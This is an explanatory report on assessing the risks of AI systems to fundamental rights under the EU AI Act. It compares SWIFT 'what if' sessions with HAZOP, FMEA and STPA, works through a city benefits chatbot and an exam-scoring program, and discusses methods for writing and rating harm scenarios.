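A threshold based partly on the number of people affected would fit the purpose of the assessment better, and could exempt the small company while including the supermarket. Until the law changes, a large private employer has a good practical reason to do a FRIA voluntarily, since it has to collect much of the same information for its DPIA anyway.

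### The risk of form-filling

A compulsory template with an automated tool encourages quick answers. ECNL calls the temptation to reduce the FRIA to a checklist "inherently dangerous", and Riehle reports FRA's concern that self-assessment can lead to minimal compliance. The penalties do little to discourage this, because Article 99(4), which sets the Act's standard fines for most operators, lists the deployer's duties under Article 26 but omits Article 27. The penalty for a missing or empty FRIA therefore depends largely on national rules.

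Defenders of the template can argue that many deployers don't know where to begin, and that a fixed set of questions at least makes them name the groups affected and set up a route for complaints. It also lets an authority compare assessments from a hundred schools. FRA adds that assessing fundamental rights leads to better-performing AI. That argument is convincing when the harm is also an error, such as wrongly failing a pupil, but less convincing when a system harms people by doing what its owner wants, such as monitoring staff closely.

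Involving the people affected is a stronger remedy, because they can object to an answer that merely sounds complete. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA*, which argues for a participatory assessment, points out that Recital 96 suggests involving them. But Article 27 does not require it. Participation can also become a formality if the school invites two parents to a meeting after it has signed the contract.

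An authority with hundreds of completed templates and few staff could look first for assessments that changed nothing. If a school found five risks but did not alter the contract, timetable, marking procedure or appeals deadline, somebody probably filled in the form after the school had chosen the program, though the program may have been unusually suitable.

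## "What if" questions: their origin, the case for them and how a session runs

People use "what if" questions to think of harms that they can then assess. They suppose a specific departure from the expected course of events and ask who would be harmed and how. For example, they might ask, "What if a pupil wins an appeal after the university places have gone?" "Is the program fair?" is not a "what if" question because it doesn't suppose that anything in particular has happened.

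The departure doesn't have to be a malfunction. In the appeal example, the school and the university may have followed their own rules, and the program may have made no more mistakes than its provider promised.

A "what if" question asks what would follow from an event without predicting that the event will happen. For example, someone can ask what would happen if the servers failed on results day without estimating the chance of a failure at, say, 5%, which could be wrong. "That would never happen" therefore doesn't answer the question, though it may later be a reason to rate the harm as improbable.

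Some software for testing models also has "what-if" in its name. It changes one input and shows how the output changes. If a pupil's mark changes when only the postcode is changed, the company has found a fault that discussion could not have established. But the software can vary only the model's inputs, so it would never reveal the late appeal, which happens after the program has run.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) explains that most internal auditors outside heavily regulated industries go through a process with the product team, ask "what could go wrong" at each step and enter the answers in a risk register. This is close to asking "what if", but the auditors start from a step and look for ways it could fail, while a "what if" question starts from an event, which may lie outside the process. A team going through the marking of papers step by step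 might never consider university admissions, because admissions are not a step in marking. The two approaches can overlap, since a team can also ask "what if" at every step.

### From chemical plants to AI audits

The structured use of these questions comes from the chemical industry. Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in 1963, according to a history of safety science by TU Delft. In a HAZOP, a team examines a plant part by part, which is thorough but slow. The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) is a quicker alternative that looks at whole systems. *Integrating an incident dataset with a question and answering language model* (Ricketts, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also dates SWIFT to the 1960s. That seems early for an alternative to HAZOP, because the chemical industry's first formal account of HAZOP only appeared in 1977. Engineers may have asked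 "what if" informally long before anyone structured the practice.

The technique later spread to food processing, healthcare and shipping, and ISO 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, includes it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists SWIFT among the methods for identifying sources of risk in the most capable AI systems. It seems to be rarely used for AI, though. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds that AI researchers have done little to adapt the general techniques of system safety engineering, even though those techniques were made for systems of similar complexity.

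Raji and her co-authors, most of whom worked at Google, came to the question differently, connecting it with responsible innovation, a school of thought that asks innovators to anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on their own assumptions, include other people and respond to what they learn. Their paper recommends "what if" questions in a single sentence and gives no procedure for asking them. SWIFT has one but was designed for fires, leaks and collisions, so the two complement each other rather well.

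### The argument for asking

Raji and colleagues write that risk-based assessments can be "limited in their ability to capture social and ethical stakes" and need anticipatory questions beside them. Put together from different parts of the paper, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Scoring the risks that a company already recognises leaves out social and ethical stakes.
2. Open questions about departures from the plan bring some of those stakes up.
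3. A team can rank what comes up and act on it.

So companies should ask such questions as well as scoring risks.

To support the first premise, the paper argues that a reliable system can still cause harm. A power plant can produce electricity without interruption while polluting its surroundings, and a check of its electricity output would find nothing wrong. The paper also cites critics who say governance based solely on risk failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis. That example shows that risk scoring can miss a major crisis, but it doesn't show that a "what if" session would have caught it.

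The AI Act weakens the first premise as a statement about the law. Article 9 requires providers to identify risks to fundamental rights, so a provider that scores only crashes and outages is breaking the rules, not following a risk-based approach too faithfully. However, a provider can consider rights and still leave a particular harm off its list. The formula for expected risk won't reveal the omission, because an unlisted event adds zero to the total, just as an impossible one would.

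Most social harms can count as risks under the Act, but scoring risks can't identify them, so "what if" questions seem to belong inside the assessment, at the step where a provider identifies risks. A few effects remain outside the Act's concept of risk. For example, if teachers who rely on the exam-scoring program gradually lose the skill of judging an essay, education suffers, but it would be hard to name a pupil whose fundamental rights this infringes. Raji and colleagues want companies to examine effects on culture and community too, which goes further than Article 9.

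Whether the second premise holds depends on who asks the questions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT*, a guide written mainly with ships in mind, acknowledges that the technique relies entirely on what the participants know. If they fail to ask an important question, a later reviewer will struggle to notice, because there is no formal structure to check the session against. For example, five engineers of similar age and background may list many harms to people like themselves but overlook harms to others.

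Part of the remedy is to involve people other than the developers. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review of a system, since developers can't always see their own assumptions. They also suggest asking people to look back on their first assessment and consider whether they might come to regret the decision. Another remedy is to use past incidents. Ricketts and colleagues connected language models to the UK military's reports on drone incidents, so that a team could ask safety questions and get answers based on recorded events. They found both models they tried useful in a SWIFT exercise. This works best for a technology with a long record of accidents, which a new AI product won't have. But the premise is only that questions bring up some of the missing stakes.

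One objection to the third premise is that the list has no natural end. Each answer invites another question, and a team could go on to consider extremely unlikely events. An organisation that can stop whenever it likes can also stop before it reaches questions it would rather avoid. The method also doesn't automatically rank the risks. The American Society of Safety Professionals, ASSP (2020), points out that the traditional "what if" analysis has no step for assessing the risks it finds, and that ISO 31010 suggests a more structured process.

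The reply is that a team can agree beforehand on the categories of question and the parts of the system to cover, and that even an incomplete list can be useful. A review of hospital studies, *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, describes a SWIFT exercise that found 102 risks. The top 20 recommendations covered an estimated 75% of the total risk the team had identified. That is encouraging for a manager with a limited budget, but the figure excludes any risks the team overlooked.

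With these corrections, the argument holds and gives a company reason to add "what if" questions to its assessment. It does not show that a finished session will have found every serious harm.

### A session on a benefits chatbot

Suppose a city wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer residents' questions about benefits. Before launch, it holds a SWIFT session.

The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a team of four to eight people, including a leader and a recorder. For a ship, the team should combine technical experts, such as a naval architect, with people who have operated one, such as a captain. The city could form a team of seven with a leader, a recorder, the chatbot's developer, a benefits adviser, someone from the call centre, the data protection officer and a person who has claimed benefits. The claimant is the easiest to leave out, because everyone else already works for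 the city or its supplier.

The leader begins by describing the system and how it should work. In the Ministry's example, a tanker carrying 50 cubic metres of fuel pumps it at 500 litres a minute into a ship's tank that holds 20 cubic metres. The team can see from these figures that an empty tank would be full after 40 minutes, with more than half of the fuel still in the tanker, so an inattentive operator could overfill it. The city's description should be equally concrete about where the chatbot gets its rules, who updates them, which languages it handles and how long it keeps conversations.

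It should also settle whether the chatbot only explains the rules or tells residents whether they qualify. The answer affects the chatbot's classification as well as the session, because Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits.

The team then turns to the prompts. The original version of SWIFT groups them into ten categories, including material problems, operating errors, utility failures, loss of containment and emergency operations. These categories also suit a chatbot. The benefit rules are its raw material, the company that hosts the language model is its main utility, and a leak of personal data is a loss of containment. Outside the process industry, the team ranks the categories by hazard and starts with the most hazardous.

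Within a category, the team first asks as many questions as it can without answering them, because discussing one question can make people forget the next. The questions may also begin with "how could" or "is it possible". When ideas run out, the leader turns to a checklist drawn from past incidents, laws and standards. The Ministry's guide contradicts itself about this checklist, telling the leader in one place to circulate it to the team for review before the session and in another to keep it from the experts who will do the brainstorming. Withholding it seems wiser, since people who have read a list tend to repeat it. An expert who can't attend can still send questions in advance for the leader to add.

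The recorder then reads out the questions one by one. For each, the team works out how the situation could arise, how the system would respond, who would suffer, and which safeguards already exist. If those are good enough, it moves on. If not, it writes a recommendation that states the problem and the objective but leaves the designers free to choose the solution. Some rows of the city's log might look like this:

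| Prompt | What if... | Cause and consequence | Existing safeguard | Probability and severity | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material problems | the chatbot quotes last year's income limit? | Nobody removed an old leaflet from its sources. A carer who now qualifies doesn't apply and loses months of payments. | Yearly review of sources | Likely, medium | Old rules disappear from answers on the day they change |
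| Human factors | a resident takes "you may not qualify" for a refusal? | The answer looks official. The resident never applies, so there is no decision to appeal against. | Disclaimer under the chat window | Likely, high | Every discouraging answer leads to a claim form or an adviser |
| Operating errors | a resident mentions a "partner" and means a business partner? | The chatbot counts the partner's income as part of the household's. The resident gives up a valid claim. | None | Possible, medium | The chatbot confirms who is in the household before applying the rules |
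| Loss of containment | a violent husband reads the chat on a shared tablet? | The browser keeps the conversation. He learns that his wife is planning to leave, and attacks her. | Session ends after 30 minutes | Unlikely, very high | Closing the chat leaves no trace on the device |
| Utility failures | the model's host is offline on the last day for heating grants? | Residents who can't get through by phone miss the grant and go without heating. | Phone line until 5 p.m. | Unlikely, medium | An outage extends the deadline |

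A test of the chatbot's accuracy might catch the old leaflet, but the cautious answer in the second row would pass, because "you may not qualify" can be true. The tablet row also involves no malfunction. It would rank low by expected risk, because the team thinks it unlikely, but first by severity. The city should put it first, because somebody could die and the objective looks like it would take little to meet.

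The ratings in the table are in words. According to the Ministry, most "what if" reviews produce only qualitative results, unless the team adds something like a risk matrix.

The team passes its recommendations to management in order of priority. The city should give each one an owner and a date so that the log can go straight into its risk register. Without an owner, the objective about the shared tablet may never be acted on.

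After the last category, the leader asks whether "anything else" comes to mind, and the team answers any new questions. It then repeats the procedure for the next part of the system and stops once it has covered the scope it agreed on at the start. Covering the scope shows how much work the team has done, but not whether it has found all the harms. The city could strengthen this stopping rule by running a second session with different people. If they identify several severe harms that the first team missed, two sessions were not enough.

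### HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

Other hazard analysis methods differ from SWIFT mostly in what the team reviews. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team reviews components, and in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), it reviews the actions by which one part of a system controls another.

| Method | What the team goes through | A question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Categories of prompts, applied to a whole system or a large part of it | What if a resident takes a cautious answer for a refusal? |
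| HAZOP | The parameters of each part, combined with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" | Why might no rule updates reach the chatbot, and what would follow? |
| FMEA | Components and the ways each could fail | How could the search for relevant rules fail, and with what effect? |
| STPA | Control actions and the situations that make them unsafe | When is it unsafe to tell a resident not to apply? |

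Unlike SWIFT, HAZOP has a natural end. If the team divides a chatbot into six parts, with four parameters each and seven guidewords, it has 168 combinations to consider, which takes 14 hours at five minutes each, but a reviewer can then see which combinations the team skipped. The Ministry of Defence considers HAZOP more rigorous than SWIFT and better at finding failures that are not obvious. It suggests running SWIFT on the whole system and HAZOP on sections where the consequences could be severe. For the city, the handling of conversations about domestic violence would be a good candidate for HAZOP.

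FMEA, which Raji and colleagues build into their audit, usually produces a numerical score. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) applies a version of it to an imagined self-driving factory vehicle. Chambers, a scientist at the UK's Health and Safety Executive, multiplies scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Failure to recognise an object, which could leave a person undetected in the vehicle's path, ranks highest of the four entries at 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. An attack on the sensors, which could also hide a real obstacle, has the highest severity score but ranks last at 10 × 2 × 8 = 160. It falls just below a route-planning fault scored at 7 × 4 × 6 = 168, whose listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys. A known problem with multiplying ranks is that the most severe entry can end up below less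 severe ones.

STPA takes into account that software rarely breaks the way a valve does. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that software causes accidents by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. An STPA team first decides which losses it wants to prevent. It then draws a diagram showing who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. Next it looks for control actions that would be dangerous if given, withheld or given at the wrong time. Finally, it works out how each of these could happen.

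For the chatbot, "don't apply" is such an action, and it is unsafe if the resident qualifies under a rule that changed yesterday. The diagram would also show that the chatbot gets no feedback about people who follow this advice, because they never file a claim. Its mistakes could go on for years without appearing in any statistics. A SWIFT team might think of this problem, but STPA requires the team to check for missing feedback when it draws the diagram.

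Leveson reports a comparison of HAZOP and STPA at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had produced 436 actions before the plant started up, but missed a shut-off requirement for a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that didn't know about the fire anticipated its causes with less than half the people and time.

This is impressive, but Leveson created STPA, and the comparison involves one plant. It also focuses on an incident that the HAZOP had missed, so HAZOP could not have come out ahead on that point. A fair estimate of how often each method misses something would need many plants, including those where the HAZOP worked and nothing happened.

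Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems, one of them an algorithm that warns of sepsis in premature babies. They found that the steps work with a few adaptations, and wrote a guide for people without training in system safety. They argue that the usual checks cover the training data or the model in isolation and so miss harms that build up from several small problems. The old leaflet, the official-looking answer and the missing feedback could together keep hundreds of people from money they are owed, even though each might seem minor to the person responsible for it.

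### Prompts for AI

Guidewords like "more" and "less" suit pressure and flow. Chambers adds words for the ways AI systems go wrong: misinterpretation, overconfidence, drift, bias amplification and generalisation failure. In the vehicle example, the vehicle might mistake a shiny floor for open space (misinterpretation), or its camera might be worse at detecting dark objects (bias amplification). Drift is a decline in performance as conditions move away from those in the training data.

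These words also work as SWIFT prompts. For the benefits chatbot, "overconfidence" could lead a team to ask what happens if the chatbot gives a precise figure for a case that even experienced advisers would refer upwards. "Drift" could lead them to ask what happens if residents start using the name of a new benefit that isn't in the model's training data. "Generalisation failure" might lead them to ask about the family whose parents live in different countries. A good prompt helps even an engineer who has never worked in a benefits office come up with questions like these.

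Chambers also warns against counting safeguards as independent when they are not. If one model checks another and both were trained on similar data, they can make the same mistake. A second model that checks the chatbot's answers against the same old leaflet would approve every wrong one. The team should check for shared errors whenever the column for existing safeguards lists another AI model.

The factory vehicle is only a conceptual case, and its hazards are mostly collisions. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) adapts HAZOP to less tangible harm in a method called EHAZOP. Guidewords such as "early", "never", "more" and "opposite" describe how a system departs from what its user expects, and the team turns each into a "what if" question. One example is what would happen if a function had less autonomy than the user expects. For the chatbot,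 it is useful to ask the reverse, such as what would happen if a resident wanted information and found that the chatbot had submitted a claim.

Five people tried the method in a workshop with an assistive robot. The guideword "more" alone led them to identify loss of privacy, dehumanisation and addiction to the robot, among other hazards. They also identified two hazards that the usual lists leave out, including erosion of the user's confidence. Participants thought they would have missed several of the hazards without the method, and found the discussion after the guidewords the most useful part. However, no second group worked without guidewords, so nobody can tell how much the guidewords added to what five thoughtful people would have found by spending time on the question.

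### How much a session finds

The best evidence on SWIFT's reliability comes from healthcare. Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012) reviewed the literature in *Beyond FMEA* and found only limited evidence suggesting that healthcare workers consider the technique credible and easy to learn and use. *Beyond FMEA* recommends using SWIFT either alone or as a first stage to identify where the slower FMEA is worth the effort. In an interview, *A new way to figure out what went wrong*, Card said there were no indications that the extra time spent on FMEA leads to better results.

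*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with the healthcare version of FMEA in a London service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little warfarin can lead to a stroke and too much to bleeding. Each method had its own group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. The same facilitators led both sessions on the same day, and both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. In the SWIFT session, the facilitators asked questions at each step, such as what would happen if staff did not obtain the patient list.

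| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The SWIFT group identified about 30 risks an hour and the FMEA group about 13, though the FMEA group also spent time rating its risks. More than half of the risks on each list were missing from the other. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it selected for further analysis. The SWIFT list included five of these in part and none in full. The seven missing entirely included the recording of a wrong dose, which is one of the most central dangers in this service.

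Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks there were in total. Biologists count fish in a lake by a similar method: they mark a first catch, release it and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. If partial matches count as half, the SWIFT group found about 32% of the risks on the FMEA list. Assuming that it also found about 32% of all the risks there were, the total is

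61 / 0.32 ≈ 190

The two lists together contain about 110 different risks, so around 80 would have escaped both groups.

The estimate is rough. It assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, but two groups will usually both notice the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the total too small. The researchers also had to decide when two differently worded risks were the same, and at first they agreed only moderately. Any matches they missed would make the total too large. The exact number matters less than the conclusion that a competent group of five can spend a morning on a familiar process and miss more than half of what could go wrong.

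Potts and colleagues conclude that SWIFT seems less effective than FMEA for clinical processes, though useful alongside it. Some of their evidence for this is shaky. They write that only the FMEA participants thought their session had identified new hazards, but their table of answers shows that all five SWIFT participants thought so, compared with four of the five FMEA participants. Both the text and the table show that FMEA changed more participants' understanding of the risks in their work (four, compared with one for SWIFT).

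A larger difficulty is that the methods differed in time and people as well as technique. The paper mentions an earlier study in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and identified few risks in common. Much of the difference between the London lists may therefore have come from who took part. If so, a company that wants to find more harms may gain more from a second team than from a better method.

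It is uncertain whether any of these figures apply to AI. The pharmacists knew their service well, and the harms were mostly physical ones that a clinician would recognise. A team assessing a new chatbot knows less about how it will behave and has to imagine harms to strangers' rights, so its list will probably be less complete. But the team could also include people with more varied experience than five colleagues from one clinic. There seems to be little direct evidence on AI apart from small pilots like Menon and Rainer's.

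The failures that both London groups shared were the most instructive. Their lists almost entirely omitted communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier investigations of incidents in the service had identified as a key problem. Neither list covered hygiene, needle safety, the accuracy of the machine that tests the blood, or possible disagreement between a patient's paper and electronic records. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the procedure and left it out of the results.

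Potts and colleagues trace many of these gaps to the task diagram. It showed only what the service controlled, so it ended where the patient passed to somebody else, which is where earlier investigations had found the most serious risks. The city could easily make the same mistake by ending its diagram at the chatbot's answer. The resident still has to fill in a form, find the right documents and perhaps deal with an official who has never seen the chatbot's advice. The researchers recommend recording issues that fall outside the boundary instead of rejecting them, and reviewing them regularly to see whether the boundary should move.

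## Writing scenarios of harm to people and society

A "what if" question, such as "What if the program marks down pupils who write in their second language?", describes a departure from the plan. A team can't rate the resulting harm until it works out what would happen next, and to whom. It does this by writing a scenario, which describes the chain of events that leads from a cause to the harm of identified people in a stated setting.

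*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) says that a well-formed scenario should name the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where safeguards may work or fail, and the final harm. The paper draws on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. For harm to people's rights, it helps to add who would notice and what could still be undone, because the people harmed, such as residents wrongly discouraged by the benefits chatbot, may never find out.

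### From a vague worry to a usable scenario

Suppose a teacher worries that the exam-scoring program "might be unfair to migrants". Nobody can estimate how probable that is, or do much about it. A usable version might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | Second-language pupils wrote few of the training papers, so the program scores unusual word order as weak argument. |
| Setting | A school that releases results at noon on the last day for accepting university places |
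| People affected | The ten or so second-language pupils who sit the exam each year, especially those with a university offer |
| Chain of events | The program gives 36 to an essay worth 52, when the pass mark is 40. It reports high confidence, so no teacher checks the paper. The university gives the place to someone else at five o'clock. The pupil appeals, and three weeks later an examiner corrects the mark. |
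| Harm | The pupil loses the place and a year. |
| Who notices | The pupil, who may simply believe the mark. The company hears of it only if the school reports the appeal. |
| What can be undone | The mark, within weeks. The place, perhaps, next year. The lost year, never. |

Each entry identifies something that someone can check or change. The company can count its training papers and test whether the program is often confident when it is wrong. The school can release its results two weeks earlier and speed up appeals. These steps may be the cheapest remedy, and they require no change to the program.

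A team can also add too much detail. Each extra detail makes a scenario less probable, yet a vivid story often seems more likely than a bare one. Touzet and colleagues warn of a related bias, judging an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind. A sensible rule is to keep a detail only if changing it would change the rating or the remedy. The hour of the deadline matters here, but the essay topic probably doesn't. The team should also note close variants, such as a pupil who loses an apprenticeship, so that it doesn't mistake one example for the whole risk.

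A scenario that ends when an error is corrected can miss much of the harm, as a case that *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham et al., 2023) describes shows. In 2020 the UK government cancelled A-level exams because of Covid-19 and used an algorithm to predict grades instead. About 40% of students received lower grades than expected, and poorer students suffered disproportionately. The government withdrew the grades after protests, but by then families were scrambling to appeal and secure university places, and universities had to cope with unexpected numbers of students.

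### Who imagines which harms

Few people know every link in such a chain. Buçinca and colleagues tested AHA! ("Anticipating Harms of AI"), a method for collecting ideas from many sources. It sets up a table with the people affected as rows and problematic behaviours of the system as columns. For each cell, it generates a vignette, a very short story in which the reader is, for instance, a job applicant whom the system wrongly judged unqualified. The vignette ends with "you may be harmed because", and a person or a language model completes the sentence.

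The researchers tried this on five uses of AI. Their columns covered 16 combinations of behaviours, such as false alarms or missed cases and single or repeated errors. For each vignette, they collected three endings from a pool of 98 crowd workers and three from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. They rejected about 40% of the crowd's responses as spam or careless work and asked for new ones. Of the 4,113 endings they analysed, only 7% made no sense or described no harm.

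The table gives the average number of different kinds of harm that each source named per affected group.

| Use of AI | Crowd | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring employees' messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating online content | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Loan applications | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

The endings from both sources together covered 22% to 36% more kinds of harm than those from the better source alone. Some of that gain may come from having more endings, because the combined set had six per vignette and each separate set had three. It would have been fairer to compare the combined set with six endings from GPT-3 alone.

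Overall, GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost opportunities and well-being, while the crowd wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning portrayals of groups. GPT-3 had received sample harms written by the researchers, which may have steered its answers.

The type of error also affected which harms were described. In content moderation, missed toxic posts led to more examples of demeaning portrayals, and false accusations led to more examples of lost opportunities. A team assessing the exam scorer should therefore also ask who suffers when the program wrongly passes a pupil. Whether the error was single or repeated made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence because some of those vignettes differed only in saying "a post" or "posts".

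The researchers showed the results to nine specialists in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. All nine found plausible harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten about content moderators, whose work is stressful. But some worried about sorting through hundreds of examples, and about teams copying the output instead of thinking. Buçinca and colleagues recommend AHA! mainly as a second check, after a team has done its own thinking. This seems right, for the same reason that a SWIFT leader should hold back the checklist until ideas run out. AHA! also starts from errors, so it can easily miss harms from a system that works as intended or that someone deliberately abuses.

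Ordinary users also miss some risks. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States using 24 scenarios about an invented chatbot, including one in which the reader asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Participants named a wide range of risks and were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as made-up facts. They were often unaware of failures that began earlier, for example in how the developer collected its data. A panel of pupils could therefore help a great deal with the later parts of the exam scenario, but the company would probably have to supply the cause.

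For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos asked people to draw on their own experience and write whole scenarios, in English or their native language, about how generative AI might affect the news. Participants then suggested ways to reduce the harm, and considered whether their story would change if the law required clear disclosure of AI-generated content, as the draft AI Act proposed. Any team can use this last step. In the exam scenario, telling pupils that a program marked their papers would change little, because the place would still be gone by five o'clock.

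*Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used a language model to write its scenarios. The prompt asked for a story of about 300 words set in the United States in 2029, with a setting, a plot and characters who have motives. It told the model not to state the harms explicitly or offer solutions, so that readers would interpret the story themselves. Such a story is useful for finding out how people react to a harm, but an assessor would have to add what the prompt left out, beginning with an explicit statement of the harm.

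These experiments are now dated, because current language models are far more capable than GPT-3 and would probably write more relevant endings. However, there seems to be little published evidence on which harms current models still overlook. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends using language models to suggest hazards and having humans select from the suggestions.

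Researchers also use models to measure harms that people have already identified. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a test of ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations. A language model scored the conversations, and human experts reviewed the scoring. The tested models promoted desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided harm in only 53.1%. Once somebody has thought of a scenario about a chatbot, a team could test it in the same way.

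### Risk factors borrowed from climate science

A team with twenty scenarios must decide which matter most. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that divides risk into four determinants. The method is based on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, and on later refinements. The paper's main example is an AI system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

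| Determinant | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The source of possible harm | Outdated training data, an opaque model |
| Exposure | The people and values within its reach | Defendants, equality, the right to a defence |
| Vulnerability | What makes them easier to harm | Poverty, ethnicity, judges and lawyers who don't understand data |
| Response | Measures that already reduce the risk | Data quality rules, human oversight, a ban on using postcodes |

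Each determinant has drivers, such as the outdated data, and Novelli and colleagues pay particular attention to how these interact. Drivers can arise separately and add to the overall risk, combine to produce a particular effect, or trigger one another in a cascade. Lawyers might spot biased data in a transparent system and have it corrected, but in an opaque one the same data could lead the system to overestimate reoffending in certain groups for years, especially if judges rely on it too much.

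The assessor also considers outside risks, such as unclear rules on liability, and risks that regulation itself creates, such as losing the benefits of a banned system. The assessor then rates the scenario's likelihood and severity and reads off a class:

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
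| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Under the Act, a system's risk class depends mostly on its use. Under the matrix, the same system could be unacceptable in one court and limited-risk in another, which better reflects how the courts differ. But the matrix rates rare disasters far too low. The emergency-call sorter, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal delay each year, would be limited-risk, and would remain so even if that chance were 15%. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that somebody else might fill in a cell differently.

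The last step is a proportionality test, adapted from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, which checks whether the class restricts the system too much or too little:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

I is how strongly the restrictions interfere with the value the system serves, and Wx is that value's general weight. C is how important it is in this scenario to protect a competing value, and Wy is that competing value's general weight. Each gets a score of 1, 2, 4 or 16. For I, these scores correspond to minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk, the last of which means a ban. Novelli and colleagues suggest that the result should lie between 1 and 4. A lower result suggests that the restrictions are too weak, and a higher one that they are too strict.

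In the example, the system serves public safety (weight 4), and the competing value is criminal culpability (weight 4, importance 4). For a ban, W = (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, which is just within the range. If the importance of culpability fell to 2, W would be 8 and the ban would be too strict.

The paper calls the class "high-risk" at this point but uses the score for a ban. With the high-risk score of 4, W would be 1, also within the range. Both a ban and permission under strict conditions therefore pass the test, so the assessor still has to make the most important choice. The scale also doubles from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 but then jumps to 16, so a ban counts as four times as restrictive as the high-risk class. Novelli and colleagues concede that nobody can fix compulsory numerical values for fundamental rights in advance, and say an assessor could compare the rights without numbers.

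They worked from drafts of the Act, and some of their proposed uses no longer fit the final Act. They expected that deployers could avoid the high-risk class by showing that a system's risk was not significant, but the Commission's draft guidelines rule out a separate assessment of risk. They also assign the Article 9 duty to deployers, whereas the final Act assigns it to providers.

The four determinants are still useful as prompts, both for the provider's risk management and for a deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment. In the exam scenario, for example, thinking about "vulnerability" can bring to mind a pupil who was not in the original version. This pupil's parents can't read the school's letters, so the pupil never appeals and the mark stays wrong.

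### Putting probabilities on a chain of events

Probabilistic risk assessment is one way to estimate the likelihood used in the matrix. Nuclear engineers use this method to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and to calculate how probable each is. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt it to general-purpose AI.

The assessor lists the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that aspect alone reached its highest plausible level. This includes harms from competence as well as from failure, since a system that is very good at persuasion may be more dangerous than one that makes mistakes. The assessor then traces each path from the system to the harm, places its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten,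 and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

The exam scenario is simple enough to calculate by hand. As before, the program wrongly fails 1 in 100 of the 500 papers that second-language pupils write each year. Suppose that it reports high confidence in 80% of those cases, that half of the pupils need the result for a university place, and that 90% of their appeals come too late:

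500 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.8

About two pupils a year would lose a place. Each percentage must apply to the cases left after the previous step. For example, if pupils with university offers appeal faster than others, the company can't use the average time for all appeals.

One objection is that most of these numbers are guesses, and multiplying them makes them look like measurements. Touzet and colleagues favour numbers but accept much of this. They warn that people give too much weight to figures that seem precise, and they don't argue that quantitative methods are more accurate than others. The problem is worse for AI. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's parts, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI model doesn't divide neatly into such parts and may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

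An assessor who avoids numbers still has to guess. "Unlikely" may mean 1 in 20 to one colleague and 1 in 10,000 to another, and they may not notice the difference. Numbers make the disagreement visible, and setting out the scenario as a chain of events shows which guesses someone can check. The school's records show how many pupils needed their result for a place and how long appeals took, and the company can test how often the program is confidently wrong.

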